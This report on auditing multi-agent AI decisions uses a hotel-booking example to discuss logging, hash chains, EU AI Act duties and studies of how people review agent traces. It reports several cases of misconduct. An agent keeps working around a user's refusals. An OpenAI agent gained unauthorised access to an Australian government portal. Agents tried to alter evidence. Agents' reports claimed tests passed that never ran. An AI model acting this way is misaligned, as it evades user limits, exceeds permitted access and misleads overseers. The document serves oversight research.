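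Refusing a prompt may not prevent what the user objected to either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, a programming agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Agents often look for another way after a refusal, which is helpful if the user objected only to the method. But if a user refuses a payment of 640 euros because it is over the limit, an agent that takes this as an objection to one large payment might try two payments of 320 euros.

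## Getting a complete record

A user who refuses a 640-euro payment can recognise two later 320-euro payments as a way around the refusal only if a record connects all three events. Each smaller payment looks fine by itself because it is under the 600-euro limit. Most such records are logs, in which a system records events such as tool calls, messages and permissions as it runs.

### What the record must hold

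To check a decision later, someone needs to know which agent acted, for whom, under what authority, what it had read, what it did, what it passed on, and what changed in the world. In the hotel booking, these facts are spread out as follows:

| Part of the record | In the hotel booking | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The personal agent, its owner and the exact version of its model | The agent's company; perhaps only the model's provider knows the version |
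| For whom | The user's account and the guest's name | The agent's company and the hotel |
| Under what authority | The 600-euro limit and the user's approval of the payment | The user, the agent's company and the payment company |
| What it had read | The list of three hotels, their descriptions and their quotes | The agent's company, if it kept copies |
| What it did | Searches, bargaining and the choice of one offer | The agent's company |
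| What it passed on | Dates, room type, amount and payee | Sender and receiver, each in its own version |
| What changed in the world | 580 euros left the account and the hotel reserved a room | The bank and the hotel |

The user starts with the original request, the agent's closing message, a card statement and perhaps a confirmation from the hotel. These are enough to check the price and the dates. To check whether the search agent left out a cheaper hotel, the user would also need the search company's log.

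The entry on authority needs more detail than companies might expect. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording the permissions in force when the agent acted, since they may have changed since installation. It also recommends that separate software, not the model's own reasoning, should decide whether to allow an action and record the decision. For the hotel payment, this software might record that it allowed 580 euros under a limit of 600, which version of the rules it applied, and when the user approved the payment. If it had also recorded an earlier refusal of 640 euros, a reviewer could notice that two later payments of 320 euros added up to the refused amount.

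The record of what the agent read should include copies of the pages, because a hotel can rewrite its description the next day. The *Infosecurity Magazine* piece points out that investigators who don't know what information an agent received may be able to reconstruct its actions but not what influenced them. They couldn't determine from a logged web address whether a flattering sentence was on the page when the agent read it.

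Such detail raises privacy concerns, since a full record of a booking could include the user's calendar and travel history. Infosecurity Magazine suggests requiring less detail from an agent that summarises public documents than from one that moves money. It also suggests that a company pick one consequential action from last week and try to explain it using only its existing records.

### Gaps between owners

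The owner of each of the six agents may log only its own side of the hotel booking. Suppose the personal agent's log shows a quote of 580 euros with free cancellation, while the hotel's log shows a non-refundable quote at the same price. Each log may accurately record what that agent understood, but neither proves what the hotel's agent sent. The opinion piece in Observer describes the same problem in a future chain of medical agents that diagnose, prescribe and dispense. If the wrong drug arrives, each company can show that its own part went well, but not what passed between them.

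Digital signatures can solve much of this problem. The hotel's agent signs its quote, and the personal agent stores the signed message and returns a signed receipt that repeats the terms. If the companies later disagree about cancellation, each can show the terms the other signed. A shared booking number in every log would let an investigator match the entries, including the instruction to the payment agent.

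An agent might accept a message and never sign for it. The personal agent can refuse to pay until it has the hotel's signature on the final terms, but it has less leverage over a search agent that charges nothing. Signed handoffs also can't show what an agent never passed on, such as a fourth hotel missing from the search agent's list.

Companies may not want such records. *Observer* argues that a record that traces the handoff also shows who is at fault, and that each company in a failed chain would rather blame the next one. A company that expects to be in the right has less reason to object, because a signed quote protects an honest hotel from a customer who invents a promise. *Observer* expects large buyers to demand records in their contracts before regulators do. Someone who books two rooms a year could not make that demand the way a firm that books 10,000 could.

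Even if every company keeps good logs, the user may have no right to see them. The user has a contract with the company behind the personal agent, and usually with the hotel that got the booking, but probably not with the search company or the two hotels that weren't chosen. If each of the six owners had an 80% chance of handing over its log, independently of the others, the user would have about a 26% chance of getting all six (0.8⁶).

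### A log that reveals later changes

A company could also edit its log before handing it over. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number called its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes all the later fingerprints.

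Suppose the hotel's agent quoted 560 euros but the payment agent paid 580. In this simplified example, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the entry's amount, dividing by 997 and keeping the remainder. The starting fingerprint is 1.

| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Edited amount | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
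| 1. Quote from the hotel's agent | 560 | 591 | 580 | 611 |
| 2. Instruction from the personal agent | 580 | 955 | 580 | 578 |
| 3. Payment | 580 | 275 | 580 | 552 |

The original chain works like this:

1. For the quote, 31 × 1 + 560 = 591, which is already less than 997.
2. For the instruction, 31 × 591 + 580 = 18,901, which leaves a remainder of 955.
3. For the payment, 31 × 955 + 580 = 30,185, which leaves 275.
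4. The company that keeps the log sends the user the last fingerprint, 275, along with the receipt.

Later, the company changes the quote to 580 to hide the overcharge. If it leaves the fingerprints alone, anyone who recomputes the first one gets 611 instead of the recorded 591. If it recomputes all three, the log is consistent again, but the last fingerprint is now 552 and the user's copy is 275. If nobody outside the company held a fingerprint, the company could rewrite the whole chain without being detected.

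This simple formula would be easy to cheat, because a quote of 1,557 euros gives the same fingerprint as one of 560. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has more than 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints and is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

If the user recomputes the chain and gets 275, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the three entries since the company sent that number. The company could still alter or delete entries added afterwards. It could also show the user one chain and the hotel another, which the user and the hotel could detect by comparing their last fingerprints.

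The chain also does not prove that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. If the log recorded the quote as 580 euros from the start, the chain would preserve the false figure. If the payment agent made a second payment and never logged it, the chain would show no gap, because it links only existing entries. The user's card statement would still show that payment. An agent with access to its own log could also falsify an entry before the software computes the fingerprint, and agents in the Hugging Face incident did try to alter evidence.

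### Who knew what about the Australian portal

The people affected by an agent's action may not know to ask for a record. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that it didn't plan to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's account of one task, researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent struggled to find the information and gained non-public access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

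The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, builds a timeline from them. Together with the prime minister's statements, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had learned of it |
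|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public files | Nobody, according to the accounts so far |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | Still only OpenAI, because the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily sweep | That team |
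| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency reports it to the national cyber security centre | The agency and the centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | Senior government |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York | The public |

The prime minister said the access happened on 18 June, while the timeline puts it at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

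Twelve weeks passed between the access and the email. For almost eight of them, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, and for the last four it knew and didn't tell the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had waited those four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was better to give notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that Australian authorities are investigating why government systems didn't detect the access when it happened.

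The agency also depended on OpenAI for an account of what the agent had taken. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open a system. On 28 September, it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The statement reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among what the model retrieved. The review was still under way when OpenAI sent the email, so the email may have been an honest report of what OpenAI knew then. But an agency that relied on it would have had less reason to replace its credentials.

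OpenAI had offered Services Australia supporting evidence, but outsiders had little evidence to examine. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's activity logs. Security researchers were using archived copies of the website to argue about whether the agent had needed to hack anything.

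OpenAI had the data but hadn't found the incident in it. A hash chain would not have shortened the delay, because nobody is known to have edited a record. Information Age reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, using around 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

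OpenAI could choose whether to inform the agency. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. The Australian government plans to introduce one in 2027.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on records, but they apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Five articles matter most for checking a decision:

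- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output, and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
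- Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same with the logs under its control, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system for most of the listed uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

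The words "under its control" leave the handoff problem largely unsolved. Two companies could each keep a perfect log of their own systems for six months without either having to record what the other's agent received.

Authorities can see more of these records than the people affected can. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the automatic logs the provider controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The provider also has to tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret logs. Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation but not to the log behind it, so the person can't check the explanation against the log. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of their personal data. The copy may include some log entries, but it wouldn't show the user which other rooms the search agent had found.

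Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other four, so its start date is less clear, but it applies only to decisions that involve high-risk systems.

A hotel booking isn't among the listed uses, so even after 2027 these articles won't require any of the six companies to keep a log of it. Someone whose bank uses AI to assess a loan application will be better protected. The six-month minimum could also be too short for travel. If a user books in January for a stay in August and arrives to find the wrong room, a company that kept its log only for the minimum period will already have deleted it.

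### What developers disclose

Where the law doesn't require a record, users depend on what developers choose to offer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave users a detailed trace of the agent's steps and reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool use. Twelve offered no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many agents sold to businesses, public information didn't show whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

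Staufer and colleagues used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and didn't test the agents. A company may therefore store far more than the Index shows, and some products have probably changed since. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and the developers of four agents offered substantive comments.

Information on safety was even scarcer. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, including evaluations and protective measures, and 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. Business agents were missing 66% of their entries, agents that operate a web browser 60%, and chat agents 44%. Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the 30 agents, so a user is unlikely to find an independent test of how well an agent's logging works.

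The other party to a transaction may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. Of the 30 agents, only seven published stable identifying details that a website could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Six appeared to be ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. If the user's personal agent did too, the hotel's log might show only what looks like a person browsing for a room, and without a shared booking number nobody could reliably match that visit to the agent's own log.

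## Reading the record

Even if all six companies handed the user full logs of every message, page and payment behind the 580-euro booking, the user would still have to find anything that went wrong. Most people would read the trace shown in the agent's interface instead of the raw logs.

The record often contains evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, using AI tools to help label them. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but nobody used it. These results concern what happened during the runs, and a person reviewing a finished task might do better.

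### Errors that people missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its trace lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone.

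In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The finished result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. Participants could step in at any time, so neither they nor the agent caught these errors. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the rates don't show how often the agent fails in general.

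The aquarium task asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save over four visits by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

Made-up prices show why this error is easy to miss. Suppose an adult ticket costs 40 dollars, a ticket for the older child costs 30, the younger child gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost 280. Daily tickets for four visits cost 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = 440 dollars, so the passes save 160. If the agent guesses 20 dollars for the older child's ticket, it gets 400 dollars for the daily tickets and a saving of 120. The arithmetic in the trace is still correct, so a reader can find the error only by noticing that the 20 dollars didn't come from the aquarium.

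The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the trace and believed it.

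### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 runs of web agents by hand and marked the steps that a reader would need to trace or verify the answer. An average run had about 12 steps, and the reader needed only 3 of them. The rest were mostly page loading, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers who supervise agents and found that, besides reading the record, they set controls in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work.

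For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays of finished tasks. For the hotel booking, they might look like this:

- Flowchart: boxes for "search", "get three quotes", "compare" and "pay", joined by arrows.
- Citations: a short paragraph that explains why the agent chose this room. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens the screenshot that supports it.
- Requirements and assumptions: a checklist of what the booking must satisfy, such as the dates and the 600-euro limit, followed by what the agent assumed, such as that the user didn't need free cancellation.

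Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two of them wrong. They could also open the full trace.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Times participants consulted the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

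The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have had easier errors. Participants also spent about a third longer with the checklist, which may explain some of its lead.

The researchers wrote the displays and annotated the screenshots by hand. They ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. A tick next to "1 to 3 June" would mean only that the agent reported booking those dates. A real product would need software, perhaps an AI checker, to write the checklist, and that software could add its own mistakes.

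### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence on the screenshot. Symbols showed whether the agent had met a requirement, contradicted it or found too little information.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely.

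The paper reports the differences between the displays as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. For example, people who recognised a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second gap gives a g of about −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new display. For accuracy, g was only 0.18.

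The reported averages also imply how many answers people got right:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their slightly higher accuracy with the new display came entirely from judging right answers, two of which they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

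The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, both groups were about equally confident. A hotel customer who double-checks only the bookings that feel doubtful would then have little to help them spot the wrong ones.

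All these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for finding errors faster includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect on confidence could be negligible or very large. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two displays. Several wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. All three studies also tested a single agent, and the participants were all staff of one firm who had used agents before.

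Zhang, Hwang and Nam's system, HANSEL, produced a similar pattern with a different design. It picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place and the evidence marked in red. If an agent looked for a flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can correct the location on the page.

Fourteen people each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat interface that showed source links. Both included the agent's steps. When participants reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were correct in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 6.05 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

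Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. If a display raised accuracy from 75% to 82%, researchers would need about 500 independent judgements per display to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Zhang and colleagues had 56 per display, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 48. The displays may therefore help people judge answers, but HANSEL's rise in confidence was large enough to detect with only 14 people.

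### Why wrong answers look right

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". Checking the process did help participants catch some errors, because they noticed that a step was missing. But many answers are wrong because the agent chose sensible steps and carried one out badly.

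Suppose one booking in ten is wrong, and the trace looks reasonable for 90% of the correct bookings and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking trace then lowers the chance that the booking is wrong only from 10% to about 9%. This may be why people did worst with the flowchart, since "search, get three quotes, compare, pay" looks the same whether or not the agent entered the right dates.

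The presence of evidence can be just as persuasive. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, people often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. A reader who did this in the aquarium example would confirm that 400 minus 280 is 120.

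A trace also leaves out what the agent never looked at. In most of the failed searches for tuna recipes, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. The list could therefore be incomplete even if every recipe on it was genuine. One participant in the third study said they were trusting the agent to have searched completely, because they could check only individual facts.

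A display can show some of these gaps. Participants liked the lists of assumptions partly because the lists pointed to other options, and participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum and answered from general knowledge. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, and their absence should make a user suspicious.

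### Detail or summary

A trace detailed enough to contain the error may be too long to read, but a summary may leave the error out. When participants in the second study ranked the displays by preference, they put the full trace last on average. Eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, and in that ranking the full trace came first.

Selecting only the relevant pages involves the same risk. Across the 96 runs, HANSEL found about 182 of the 211 pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. If the agent's mistake was on one of the other 29, a user who looked only at HANSEL's selection would miss it.

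The shortest summary is usually the agent's own closing message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,115 programming sessions and found that the messages referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims.

More seriously, agents sometimes reported actions they hadn't taken. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed no test run. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server but hadn't done so. A person who checked 99 claims found nothing in the log to support 63 of them. The 99 were sampled from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the result isn't a general error rate.

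When an agent departed from its original plan, its report also tended to be closer to that plan than its actions had been. The measure covers only the order and type of actions, such as reading or editing a file, so it doesn't show that the reports misstated the results. But if booking agents do the same, a user who judges by whether the process looks reasonable may be reading about a tidier process than the one that took place. For example, an agent that planned to compare three hotels and gave up after two might still report comparing three.

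One possible compromise is to let readers move between levels of detail. *DiLLS* (2026) arranges the behaviour of several agents in layers, with the log details of each operation at the bottom. Its study with 12 people examined whether this helped developers find failures faster and feel more confident in their diagnosis. Given the results for Magentic-UI and HANSEL, greater confidence alone would not be a reason to use DiLLS.

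### When users change their standard

Readers may also disagree about what counts as an error, or change their minds about what they want while reading. In the first study, one participant noticed the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, or wanted the results in a different format once they had them.

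The aquarium's prices varied by day. Three participants noticed this, and one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. In the made-up example, suppose adult tickets cost 32 dollars on weekdays. Four weekday visits would then cost 4 × (2 × 32 + 30) = 376 dollars, and the passes would save 96 dollars instead of 160. The same trace can therefore be right for a family that visits on weekends and wrong for one that visits on weekdays, and there is nothing in the request about which days the family would go.

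A checklist written before the agent starts can't include a wish that the user forms later. Participants in the third study asked for a way to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Keeping the original list would also help. If a hotel customer sees the offers and then decides they want a pool, the original list would show that the agent had met the request it was given.

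### What has helped people find errors

In at least one experiment, changing how the reasoning was displayed clearly improved people's checking. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten worked solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 85.6% for students given a graph that linked each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

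Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so these percentages are weak evidence of the students' skill. But the students also had to name the faulty step, which is much harder to guess. They named it correctly 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the graph.

The graph may have worked where the flowchart failed because a maths problem contains all the facts needed to check its solution. Laying out the steps clearly then exposes the mistake. With a hotel booking, a graph could show the user how the room price, tax and fees add up to 580 euros, but not whether the search agent overlooked a cheaper room.

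Another approach is to ask readers questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before making a final judgement, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

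Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load, although participants found the what-if questions more helpful. The group asked about assumptions also revised its first impressions most often, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks. A booking agent could ask, "I assumed you don't need free cancellation. Is that right?" The user could answer without reading any of the trace.

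Time and recent experience seem to matter too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people check code written by an agent. Some of the code had a hidden defect that the automatic tests missed, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They left the defect in place in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

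Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, although the longer time includes the repair. How thoroughly participants thought they had checked was a better sign of success than how confident they were. Those who caught one defect and missed another usually reported checking more thoroughly when they caught the defect. Users may therefore learn more by asking themselves what they checked than how sure they are.

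Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Programming skill also helped, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People can also find errors using knowledge that isn't in the record. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents corrected one another's errors while running experiments. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The data cover only errors someone noticed, so they don't show how many the team missed. Similarly, a hotel customer who knows the city may see at once that the agent picked a hotel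 near the wrong station, even if every step in the trace looks fine.

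## Finding which agent caused a result, and why

A user who finds that the hotel is near the wrong station still doesn't know which of the six agents made the mistake. Asking the personal agent may not settle the question, because the reason it gives may not be the reason it acted on. Researchers use different experiments to study which agent caused a mistake and whether an agent's stated reason is the real one.

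### The earliest mistake that mattered

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the definition that most studies of the first problem use. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. To test a mistake, an investigator takes the record of the failed run, replaces the wrong action with a right one, leaves everything before it unchanged, and works out whether the run would then have succeeded.

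Suppose the user asked for a double room from 1 to 3 June, but the agents paid for 8 to 10 June. The booking went through three handoffs:

| Handoff | What happened | Would correcting it have saved the booking? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search agent to personal agent | The search agent lists hotels with rooms free from 8 to 10 June | Yes |
| 2. Personal agent to hotel's agent | The personal agent asks for a quote for those dates without comparing them with the request | Yes |
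| 3. Personal agent to payment agent | The payment agent receives an amount and a payee, and pays | There is no mistake to correct, because it never saw the dates |

The decisive error is the search agent's list. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which places the blame at the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the later agent is to blame. So if the personal agent was supposed to compare the dates, the blame moves to the second handoff. The user may find this answer more useful, since they can replace their own agent but cannot control the search company's.

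### Failures without a single cause

Now suppose the hotel's agent also reserved a single room by mistake. Correcting only the dates or only the room would still leave the user with the wrong booking. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines a correction as changing one step and letting the run continue from there. If the other mistake would still happen after either correction, there is no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that all later steps are corrected too. That makes the wrong dates decisive, even though the hotel's agent would still have reserved a single room.

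An agent can also follow a bad instruction faithfully. If the personal agent asks for "the cheapest double room in early June", a hotel's agent that sells a room for 8 June has done as it was told. Liao and colleagues' rules for such cases separate whoever wrote a plan from whoever carried it out, so the personal agent is at fault. But if the user wrote "early June", the personal agent followed its instruction too. Whether it made a mistake then depends on whether it should have asked the user which dates they meant, and nobody can determine that from a log.

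Harm can occur even when nobody made a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term diffuse causation for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. For example, a thousand personal agents might search for rooms on the same evening, and each hotel's agent might reasonably raise its price in response. The participants caused the high price only as a group. The framework also distinguishes the agent that caused an outcome from whoever authorised the action. In a hotel booking, these could be two different companies.

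According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) found 14 kinds of multi-agent failure in more than 1,600 runs, and poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. Verification failures are a third broad group, alongside coordination and design failures. In the hotel booking, a design failure might be that no agent had the job of comparing the dates, and replacing the blamed agent with a better one would do little to fix that. A coordination failure might be that the personal agent never passed on the number of guests, and a verification failure might be that it announced success without reading the hotel's confirmation.

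### The 2025 starting point

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. Software assembled 126 of the systems for particular questions, and people built the other by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

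The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. Averaged over both types of system, and over trials with and without the correct answer to the original question, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
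| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than guessing at naming the step, where a different method scored best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires reading the whole record, while a single faulty step is easy to miss in a long text. On the longest records, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

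The methods did better in aggregate. Across all the failures of the hand-built system, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This helps a company decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help a user find out which agent caused a particular bad booking.

### Better methods in 2026

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest 2026 scores on all 184 failures, with 72.3% for identifying the agent and 52.7% for identifying the step. The method links each step to the later steps that used its information. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what became of it, and uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed.

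In one of the failures, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent had left it out of the comparison. The method used the links between the steps to identify step 16 as the source of the error, and the experts had chosen the same step.

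Newer models alone don't explain the improvement. GLM-5.2, the model behind the best result, found the right step in only 17.9% of cases when it read the whole record at once. Liao and colleagues used the older GPT-4o, but traced how errors spread and looked for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. They found the right step in 50.0% of the failures from generated systems and 32.8% of those from the hand-built one, or about 45% overall.

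If these scores carried over to hotel bookings, more than one in four complaints would still go to the wrong company. But the method from Deng and colleagues came within three steps of the error 71.7% of the time, so it could at least show a person where to start reading.

Real records can be much longer than these. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested their method partly on 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps. The method starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs and repeated details such as numbers and names. For the hotel booking, it would go from the payment to the quote and then to the search agent's list, skipping unrelated restaurant searches. In their main comparison, it found the exact step that caused the failure 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more often than the best rival, while processing 66% to 90% less text.

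A model may also settle on a plausible cause before it has read enough. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the records of 50 long failures and asked it to classify what had first gone wrong in each. It scored 0.471 out of 1. Asking it three more times to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but asking it to challenge its answer with evidence it hadn't yet read raised the score to 0.608.

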